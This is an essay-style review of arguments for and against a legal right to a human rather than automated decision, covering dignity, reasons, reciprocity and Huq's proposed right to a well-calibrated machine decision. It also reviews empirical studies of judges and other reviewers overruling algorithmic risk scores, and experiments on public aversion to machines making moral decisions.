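1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. An organisation that lets a machine decide a serious matter about someone treats her as a mere object.
3. Therefore, no organisation may let a machine decide such a matter.

The first premise comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. But under that law, a human would have given the order. Since humans can also treat people as objects, anyone defending the second premise has to explain why a machine's decision treats people that way.

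Huq doubts that "dignity" can justify a right to a human decision. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices used the word in five different senses. Huq also points out that a human decision can be more degrading than an automated one. A welfare applicant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in minutes and may simply dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

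In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka makes the premise more precise by drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. If a court sentences a man to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, he deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in his particular life and who tells him the decision. Without such a person, the decision would be an injustice even if human experts agreed that it was correct.

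Huq's welfare example does not refute this, because an applicant can feel at ease with a machine and still not receive this kind of respect. A machinist might reply that someone can take responsibility without deciding each case. For example, the director of an insurance company could adopt a program and answer publicly for all its refusals. But Susienka worries that people have a responsibility for one another and hand it over when they let machines make life-altering decisions. Having someone to blame does not remove this worry, because the director knows that refusals can kill but knows nothing about the patient being refused.

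The reply succeeds, but it also counts against some human decisions. If the patient deserves someone who appreciates his situation, then a judge who sentences 40 people in a morning without appreciating any of their situations wrongs them too. The argument also applies mainly to decisions about life and liberty. A refused loan, the standard example of a decision under Article 22, is rarely that serious.

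In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity of judicial office from the dignity of persons. The French senators who called judicial decisions "essentially human" may have had something like the dignity of the office in mind. If machine judges would degrade the office, that is a reason to keep them out of court even when a defendant would prefer one. This reason supports a rule about courts but does not give the defendant a right of her own.

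### Individual judgment

A second argument starts from the limits of rules:

1. Any general rule will sometimes give the wrong result in a case that its makers did not foresee.
2. A person who faces a serious decision has a right to a decision-maker who can recognise such a case and depart from the rule.
3. Only a human can recognise such a case.
4. Therefore, she has a right to a human decision-maker.

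Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision. For example, a landlord may want to know whether someone will be a good tenant, but the program only calculates how often similar people pay late.

Many people put this as a complaint about statistics. Huq replies that human judgment also depends on generalisations, and that a state wrongs no one by generalising when it makes every driver wear a seat belt. But Huq finds one real difference, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend walking past believes it because the screen looks blue. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was merely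 unlucky, but something must be wrong with the friend's eyesight.

This matters when a court decides what someone did. If courts convicted people based on the odds for their group, nobody would gain by behaving well, and punishment would not deter crime. Huq thinks the defendant cannot complain about this, because deterrence is the state's interest. That seems too quick, because the defendant could object that the court would have convicted her whether or not she did it. But Huq is right that governments mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do, and nobody can see the future as the friend saw the screen.

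The second premise also has limits. If the law sets a speed limit of 50, a driver's good reason for doing 60 may be irrelevant whoever hears it. Where the law does allow for unusual facts, Huq worries about who will present them. The example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and so could not get federal housing assistance. The program had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that her story is misleading because it leaves out the other people who would appeal, some of whom would persuade the reviewer without deserving to.

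Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants for housing assistance and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Of the 200 people who appeal, 40 were wrongly refused. If the human reviewer accepts 30 of those 40 appeals and a fifth of the other 160, she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 32 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 52. The review doesn't help the ten wrongly refused people who never appealed. Huq expects wealth and social class to influence who appeals, so these ten may be among the poorest.

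This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Leaving a family homeless is usually worse than helping one that narrowly failed to qualify, so 30 corrections may outweigh 32 new mistakes. Huq would answer that housing is scarce and that an undeserving applicant may take a home from a needier one. The argument from individual judgment cannot settle by itself whether a right to review does more good than harm, because that depends on how well reviewers judge and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

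The third premise has weakened most since 2020, when a typical scoring program accepted a fixed list of inputs and could not take account of a hospital stay unless the list had a field for it. Language models can take the applicant's letter as input. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because its predictions would come from correlations between features of legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. It would make an exception because similar texts had usually led to one, without a good judge's understanding of why the rule should not apply.

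The applicant gets her exception either way. If she still has a complaint, it is about reasons, namely that nobody understood why she should have the exception.

### Reasons

1. A person who suffers a serious decision has a claim to the reasons for it.
2. A statement gives the reasons for a decision only if the decision-maker acted on them and can answer for them.
3. A machine can neither act on reasons nor answer for them.
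4. Therefore, a machine's decision deprives her of something to which she has a claim.

Huq disputes the first premise by listing actions that officials take without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explanation, and trial judges often reject objections to evidence without one. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. These points are stronger objections to a right to reasons for every decision than to the first premise, which covers only serious decisions.

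For serious decisions, Huq also replies that people supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose what the program should predict and which data it should learn from. Because those reasons are fixed in code, officials may find them harder to bend afterwards. This is a good answer to an applicant who asks why the program counts late payments, but it doesn't help one who asks why her illness made no difference if nobody who built the program thought about illness.

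Chatbots have made the second premise more important, because a machine can now write whatever reasons the law requires. Pasquale (2025) discusses this change in *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, using the example of unemployment benefits in Nevada, where AI was attractive because it could cut the time for a decision from three hours to five minutes. Yee-Fui Ng, whose book Pasquale was discussing, replied in AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025) that writing a justification is different from doing the thinking behind it. If a chatbot could have defended the opposite result just as fluently, a claimant who refutes its letter may be refuting reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

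*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) adds that giving reasons also restrains the person who gives them. An official who has to explain her decision thinks about her reputation, her colleagues and the court that may review it, while a program has no reputation to protect. This only partly helps the humanist, because a machinist can reply that the law demands reasons to curb human whims, which a program doesn't have.

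It is also uncertain whether humans satisfy the second premise. Huq considers human minds roughly as opaque as learned models. Cox raises the less familiar problem that judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do, and that a rational response to this uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the demand for an explanation. Suppose a judge is 60% confident that a sentence should reflect only the seriousness of the crime, which would mean four years, and 40% confident that it should also protect the public, which would mean nine. If she weights each answer by her confidence, she arrives at six years (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9). Neither theory recommends six years, so she cannot justify the sentence by a principle she believes. She can still give the defendant a partial explanation of her own by telling him honestly that she was torn and why, and he can argue with her about it.

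Some scholars base the argument on a duty to take care rather than a duty to state reasons. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl 2023) argues that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, covering both what they find out and how they act on it. Decision-makers sometimes violate these duties by using automated systems, and this counts heavily against opaque systems. A bank that fully understood a simple program might fulfil the duties while using it, so the argument is mainly against opacity. Our interest in understanding ourselves and our surroundings, which Bygrave calls "cognitive sovereignty", likewise mainly supports a demand for machines that people can understand.

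### Reciprocity

The most direct answer to the Better Decision Argument concerns who may judge, and sets aside how well they do it:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others must be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
3. Therefore, a machine may not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, use the term role-reversibility for the requirement that those who judge could also be judged. Their model is the criminal jury, where a juror knows that she could one day be the defendant. In their view, this makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. They consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim that juries arose because of it. They accept that robots could serve as jurors once robots can also be defendants.

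*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that the first premise holds for human judges but perhaps not for machines. Role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, one reason to make lawmakers and judges live under their own rules is that people who are exempt tend to become careless or cruel towards those who are not. A machine without interests of its own would not be tempted to favour itself.

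Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for the right, because it is discretionary and nobody has a claim to it. But someone can have a claim to a chance of something without a claim to the thing itself. A person who buys a lottery ticket has no right to the prize, but she has been cheated if her number was never in the draw. Likewise, a defendant could have a right to a court capable of mercy.

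Human judges do not always meet the requirement either. An immigration judge who is a citizen, for example, cannot be deported. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed, and perhaps it is enough that she could have been born elsewhere. Even on that reading, the argument is about self-government, so it covers courts and perhaps public agencies, but not banks, which do not judge customers on behalf of their fellow citizens. Reciprocity therefore supports the French ban on automated court rulings much better than it supports Article 22.

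### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

The remaining ground Huq considers for the right is the effect of machine decisions on society. If decisions cost almost nothing, a state may use its powers more often. Armed drones are the extreme case. Those who own the data and the computers may gain power over everyone else, and the law may stop developing if no judge reinterprets it. Huq shares some of these worries but considers an individual right a poor remedy, because scattered individuals seldom use their rights in a way that shifts power. A legislature can instead break up a powerful company or order audits.

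Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Under this right, the program must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the usual industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 of the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk of default do default. Huq reasons that correcting a program helps everyone it will classify, while correcting one decision helps one person and may delay the program's repair.

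Equality is hard to define here. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and the program performs as follows for two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but would not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
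| Share of harmless people flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot equalise both the reliability of its flags and the rate at which it flags harmless people. Huq acknowledges this conflict and notes that human judges face it too. But someone still has to make a moral and political choice about which inequality to accept before anyone can call the program well calibrated.

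In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) questions whether such measures are the right target, because an algorithm's statistical properties often show little about what happens to people. A benefits algorithm might make no errors on the data it receives, yet claimants could still lose money because the agency takes months to enter their documents.

The right Huq proposes would also leave some victims of error without a remedy. On Huq's view, Catherine Taylor was wronged if a flawed system classified her, but not if a good system made a rare mistake. Huq compares this to criminal trials, in which we knowingly accept some false convictions. But criminal law also lets convicted people appeal, even though we know some guilty people will win.

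Huq would not use machines where the data are poor, where nobody can measure the thing that matters (good teaching, for example), or where the decision has an ethical component. The last exclusion concedes much of what the critique disputed. Deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, for example, requires someone to judge how much risk to the public justifies locking up a person whom no court has convicted. Huq and the humanists may therefore agree about many decisions today, but for different reasons. For Huq the limit is technical and would lapse if machines became good at moral questions, whereas for Susienka or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson it would remain.

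### Shany's case for a new human right

Many governments have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, although philosophers still disagree about it. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of these proposals, finds that these governments have authority over most of the world's population and that the public has paid little attention. It distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out in advance, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. Different philosophical arguments support different rights. The argument from reciprocity supports exclusion, while the need to correct mistakes justifies only a right to contest decisions.

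In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) asks whether this legal right could become a human right. It would then belong to everyone regardless of status, nobody could revoke it, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as refrain from their own. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany considers the right hard to derive from privacy, free expression or due process, so it would have to be a new one.

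Shany compares the case for a right to a human decision with how earlier human rights gained recognition. Advocates of those rights made moral claims, analysed a problem that the right would solve, and pointed to broad political support. Lawmakers have made moral claims for the new right, citing arbitrary power, lack of accountability, discrimination, and the indignity of decisions made without empathy. In analysing the problem, they have pointed to how fast AI is spreading. They have seldom claimed broad support across nations, but Shany expects that to change. By December 2023, 31 states had ratified the modernised Convention 108, which needs 38 to enter into force. An African Union convention with a similar right had taken effect that June after 15 states adopted it.

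Shany concludes that the right is well on its way to recognition. This is a forecast about law, and Shany calls the criteria mostly descriptive. They show how people have justified new rights in the past, but do not test whether those justifications were sound. Citing dignity in a preamble does not answer Huq's question about what dignity means. The texts also disagree about which decisions the right covers and how much a human must do. In a separate white paper on an international AI bill of human rights, Shany recommends starting with informal, non-binding standards, which would give states time to settle such differences.

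### How much weight lawmakers should give to a moral aversion

If most people in a country feel a moral aversion to machine decisions, its parliament has to decide what to do about that aversion, even if none of the four arguments fully persuades its members.

One view is that the aversion is evidence of a real wrong, even if nobody has yet explained the wrong well. People often recognise an injustice before they can say what makes it one. Huq concedes that the right to a jury may reflect a widely shared moral intuition, but does not treat that as decisive. The number of people who share an intuition matters less than where they got it. If a million people dislike machine judges because they saw the same films, their agreement adds little evidence of a wrong. Psychologists have traced the aversion partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, and that belief is at least relevant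 to whether machines should judge.

People's aversion to automated decisions may also fade. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), which sides with Huq, suggests that the public may one day call for governments to use AI to make decisions. Huq similarly expects that what seems dehumanising to us may seem ordinary to our children. If the aversion did fade, it would be weaker evidence that automated decisions are wrong, but it would still be some evidence, because people also get used to things that are wrong.

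On another view, the aversion is a preference, and a democracy may honour preferences without proving them correct. A town can limit the height of buildings because its residents like the view. Huq criticises the demand for human review, which he suspects is "little more than an aesthetic preference". Such a preference would be enough to justify a height limit, but not a right that overrides other people's interests. Shany similarly accepts in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that not every personal preference deserves to become a right.

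The third view treats the aversion as a bias that lawmakers should correct, or at least not write into law. Widespread moral feelings have sometimes been wrong. In the 1950s, most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and many states banned it. The comparison is imperfect because that disapproval was directed at the people it harmed, whereas an aversion to machines can harm people who would have received better decisions from them.

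In a hypothetical city, judges wrongly jail 100 of every 1,000 defendants awaiting trial. A program would wrongly jail 60, treat every group more fairly than any available judge does, and explain each decision. If the aversion is evidence of a wrong, the program may wrong all 1,000 defendants slightly, but it would spare 40 of them an unjust stay in jail. The parliament cannot tell from the aversion which matters more. It needs an argument such as Susienka's, and the 40 people the program would spare can also appeal to dignity.

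If the aversion is only a preference, it matters whose preference it is. Most voters will never be defendants, so a law that required human judges would satisfy them while harming the 40. The city could instead let each defendant choose between a judge and the program, which would respect the preference of the person who bears most of the harm. This works less well if judges also release more dangerous people, because their victims would then bear some of the harm.

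The aversion is hard to call a bias in this case, because a bias involves some error and everyone is assumed to know that the program is better. Someone who still wants a human judge has made no mistake about the facts, so a critic has to argue that her values are wrong. In real life, though, some people probably support human judges because they overestimate them, and better information could correct that.

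If a judge with full authority, good training, the complete file and enough time decided a case by tossing a coin, hardly anyone would accept the decision, even though a human made it. If moral reactions are evidence, this one suggests that people want somebody to weigh the case, and that they want a human because they know of nothing else that can. The judge would in effect have handed the decision to a very simple machine. European regulators would not count her involvement as meaningful, because she did not consider the data.

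A parliament that wanted to follow people's preferences would have to find out what they are. A law that guaranteed only a human decision-maker would allow a judge to decide by tossing a coin, and a survey that offered only a choice between a human and a machine could not show that people wanted something else.

The two cases can be combined to test for bias by asking someone whether she would choose the fairer program or the judge with the coin for her own hearing. If she picks the judge, she values having a human decide more than having her case considered, a preference that none of the four arguments supports. If she picks the program, her aversion has a limit, and lawmakers can ask how much worse a human decision would have to be before she reached it. They could then offer a human decision to anyone who wants one and is willing to bear the risk. An outright ban on machine decisions also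 binds people who would prefer the machine, so it needs support from at least one of the four arguments, which are strongest for criminal courts and decisions about life and death.

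## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

A right to human review protects people from a faulty program only if reviewers can tell when the program is wrong. Lawmakers have mostly assumed they can. Researchers have tested this assumption on judges, police officers, bank staff and members of the public. The results are mostly discouraging, although some reviewers do better than the program they check.

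### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

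Rules against solely automated decisions don't cover many of the most controversial cases, because a judge or social worker usually makes the final decision. A right to review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to use it. Those who use it may wait a long time for a reviewer who, in Green's view, is unlikely to improve the decision.

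Green is almost as sceptical about meaningful human involvement. Regulators want reviewers who can overrule the program, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But many officials already have the power to overrule algorithms and use it badly. In some studies, explanations made people trust a program's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

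Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a poor algorithm look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they did not make the decision to use such a system.

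Green would therefore have the main check take place before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could use it only after public review and approval. Green accepts that reviewers might improve. For example, people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. How much such methods could help is an open question.

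### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Green's evidence includes a case of automation bias in which London police using live face recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a program's advice after seeing it make errors, even when it still predicts better than a human. Psychologists call this tendency "algorithm aversion." It is a doubt about the program's accuracy, unlike moral aversion to machine decisions.

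*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the general public. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to ignore correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' training or experience may have helped them resist bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. A benefits office that taught its staff only to distrust a program might therefore catch more of the program's mistakes but still reverse many correct decisions.

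Reviewers may also judge advice by what they already believe. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of crime prediction software. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This gives some support to human review, because experienced officers can reject recommendations that make no sense, though prejudiced officers can also reject fair ones.

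*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Participants usually have no backlog of cases and harm nobody if they are wrong. Field studies of courts avoid this problem because the judges are deciding the cases of real defendants.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large US city. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

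Comparing judges with a program is hard because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released people whom the strict ones would have detained. This let the researchers estimate how such people behave after release. The researchers then compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that neither looked worse merely for being lenient.

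When judges overruled the program, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, for every 1,000 defendants released, 24 more missed court or were arrested again than if the program had chosen the same number to release. Since the number released is the same in both cases, the judges must also have detained 24 more people who would have done neither.

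The other 10% of judges did better than the program. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing about someone in an unrelated case who was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges also detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them next.

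This is strong evidence that adding a human can increase errors if nobody controls who reviews decisions and how well they do it. It also shows that review can work, and courts might improve it by teaching judges which facts matter. Public pressure seems less promising. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

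A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to the human judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied first hearings at which a judge either demanded cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw a program's recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
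|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Program recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and program disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The recommendations brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to the program's but did not make them more accurate. The program alone would have done worse than the judge, particularly because it would have required bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that model dates from 2024 or earlier, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

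The table suggests why this trial and the bail study had different results. The program in Dane County recommended cash bail much more often than the judge demanded it. It may have done poorly partly because the people who set its thresholds were cautious, and not because it failed to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in leniency by holding the release rate fixed. A county could make an overcautious program more lenient without having a judge review every case, but until it did, the judge would spare some defendants unnecessary bail.

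Judges may also pay too little attention to recommendations for their quality to matter much. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a larger effect in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that judges risked less blame for a mistaken decision if the program had recommended that decision. French senators had feared in 1977 that people would avoid responsibility in this way, although in Kentucky the result was more leniency.

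### Whether reviewers add or remove discrimination

In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright reported that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others. Another Kentucky study, from 2019, found that judges were more likely to overrule a moderate score and demand cash bail if the defendant was Black, according to The Intercept (2020).

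*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers working mainly for the European Commission, tested whether reviewers remove a program's bias. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

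About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" program that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and the rest saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either program, and they followed neither closely. Those who decided without a program favoured women. The fair program removed this preference, while the generic program led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The fair program did not reduce bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

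In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An employee who judges independently of the program may therefore not help an applicant much if the employee is not also independent of the employer. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the program. Portugal's data protection authority had found that a university's plan to score students for cheating also lacked clear guidance of this kind.

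In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports to investigate after seeing a program's prediction of whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an evaluation that Green cites, found that the staff overrode many of the program's errors, even though the county asked for a written justification and a supervisor's approval. Like the better bail judges, they may have had relevant information that the program lacked. Those judges were also fairer than the bail program when they overruled it, so human discretion does not always add discrimination.

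### Laws that add a human without a role

These studies mostly test whether reviewers correct errors or bias, but lawmakers may want a human involved for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for humans. Besides correcting a program, a human may keep the system working when the program fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the affected person's dignity or take responsibility. The human may also be there to slow the process down or to preserve a job.

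Lawmakers often require a human without choosing among these roles. Crootof and colleagues call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice, for example, that algorithms handle unusual cases badly, and add a human because humans handle them well. They overlook the new problems that combining the two creates. A loan officer who would notice an unusual application when deciding alone may miss it after confirming 200 of a program's refusals in a row.

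Each role also needs a different kind of reviewer. A bank employee who is supposed to correct errors needs to understand credit and find out how her earlier decisions turned out. If she is supposed to answer for refusing a loan, she needs enough power over the decision to be fairly blamed for it. To treat the applicant with respect, she may need to talk to him. A law that requires only "a human" lets the bank choose the cheapest of these arrangements.

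Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether humans or machines should decide. They want lawmakers to specify the human's role and then regulate the people, the software and the organisation together, as regulators of railways and nuclear reactors do. They cite the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid. The draft, like the final Act, directed oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include both non-discrimination and dignity, which may require different kinds of oversight, since someone who is good at detecting bias across a thousand decisions may never speak to any of the people concerned.

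In some systems the human reviewer does almost nothing. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automation" if it is fully automated except that people rubber-stamp its results. According to the EU's border agency, a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner doubts that guards would have much longer to assess an automated warning. Laws on purely automated decisions may not apply because a guard took part, yet the guard can be liable for a result she hardly influenced. Courts and regulators have tried to close this gap by treating rubber-stamped decisions as solely automated, but they first have to find out that the reviewer only rubber-stamped the result.

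The person affected may not discover it either. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore distinguish between whether a human takes part in a decision and whether one appears to. They call a false appearance of human involvement "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object, such as an electric candle.

| | A human influences the decision | No human influences the decision |
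|---|---|---|
| It seems human | Manifest humanity, such as an ordinary court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity, such as a program's refusal that an employee signs unread |
| It seems automated | Faux automation, such as a robot that a hidden person steers | Full automation, such as a lottery draw |

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think the appearance of human involvement has some value in itself. American judges must step aside even if they only appear biased, because people's trust in a court depends partly on what they can see. But a false appearance of human involvement can do harm. If a rejected applicant believes that the employee who signed her letter considered her case, she will not know that she could challenge the decision as automated. Voters also cannot properly debate whether programs should decide on loans if they think people still do.

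Human review can improve a decision without the applicant knowing it took place. If a bank employee studies an application carefully but the bank sends an anonymous automatic message, the applicant may still object that a machine refused her. The bank could answer her moral objection by telling her who decided and how, without changing the decision.

### Review for accuracy and review for moral reasons

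If review is meant to reduce errors, a reviewer is useful only if she improves decisions. Most of the judges in the bail study did not, so the city could have reduced errors by letting only its most skilled judges overrule the program. It is harder to tell whether a reviewer improves decisions when there is no agreed right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) gives the example of college admissions, where reviewers weigh criteria that have no common measure.

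If human review is meant to honour a moral aversion to machine decisions, it can succeed without improving accuracy. A judge who studies a defendant's file and reaches the wrong conclusion has still given her a human decision. A parliament might accept 24 more mistaken releases per 1,000 in order to keep decisions human, although much of the harm would fall on the 24 harmless people in jail.

But the judge must actually consider the case. In the bail study, judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A defendant who wanted a person to weigh the facts might accept this if the judge had read the report carefully, but one who also wanted to be heard would not. A judge who ignored the report and released defendants strictly in order of the program's risk scores would have made fewer errors than most of her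 colleagues, but she would not have met the objection of a defendant who didn't want a machine to decide.

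## Whether the rights match public attitudes

A rule like Article 22 matches public attitudes only if many people object to having a machine decide their case, and if that objection weakens roughly where the rule stops applying. Psychologists and pollsters have studied both conditions, mostly by describing imaginary decisions and asking people how acceptable those decisions are.

### Experiments on machines making moral decisions

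Bigman and Gray published nine studies of the aversion in 2018. They recruited Americans and Canadians on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine facing a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
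| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably remain paralysed without an operation. The operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants found the computer less acceptable than the doctor whether the child lived or died. But the doctor whose patient died also scored below the midpoint of 3, which suggests that some participants disliked anyone taking this risk on behalf of an absent family.

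In the missile study, participants read that the computer totally lacked compassion, which might have turned them against it. Bigman and Gray repeated the study without that description and got almost the same result, 2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the computer.

Giving the machine an expressive voice and describing it as able to feel did not make it significantly more acceptable. A higher success rate did, at least when participants could compare the computer with a doctor. When both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time, 72% chose it. In another version, where each participant rated only one decision-maker, the computer scored lower than the doctor, and a higher success rate did not measurably improve its score.

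Most participants therefore set their aversion aside when the machine was clearly better and a child's life was at stake. Some may still have thought it wrong for a computer to decide, but less wrong than accepting a higher risk of death. The 28% who kept the doctor came closest to an absolute aversion, although some may not have believed the figures.

Other researchers have found a similar reluctance. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory study by Gogoll and Uhl found that people strongly resisted delegating tasks that affected somebody else to a machine. In *Robo-investment aversion*, Niszczota and Kaszás found that people especially preferred humans for investments with moral implications. Participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reported more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI than towards a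 human driver. Because these studies used different tasks, their agreement suggests that the aversion does not depend on one scenario.

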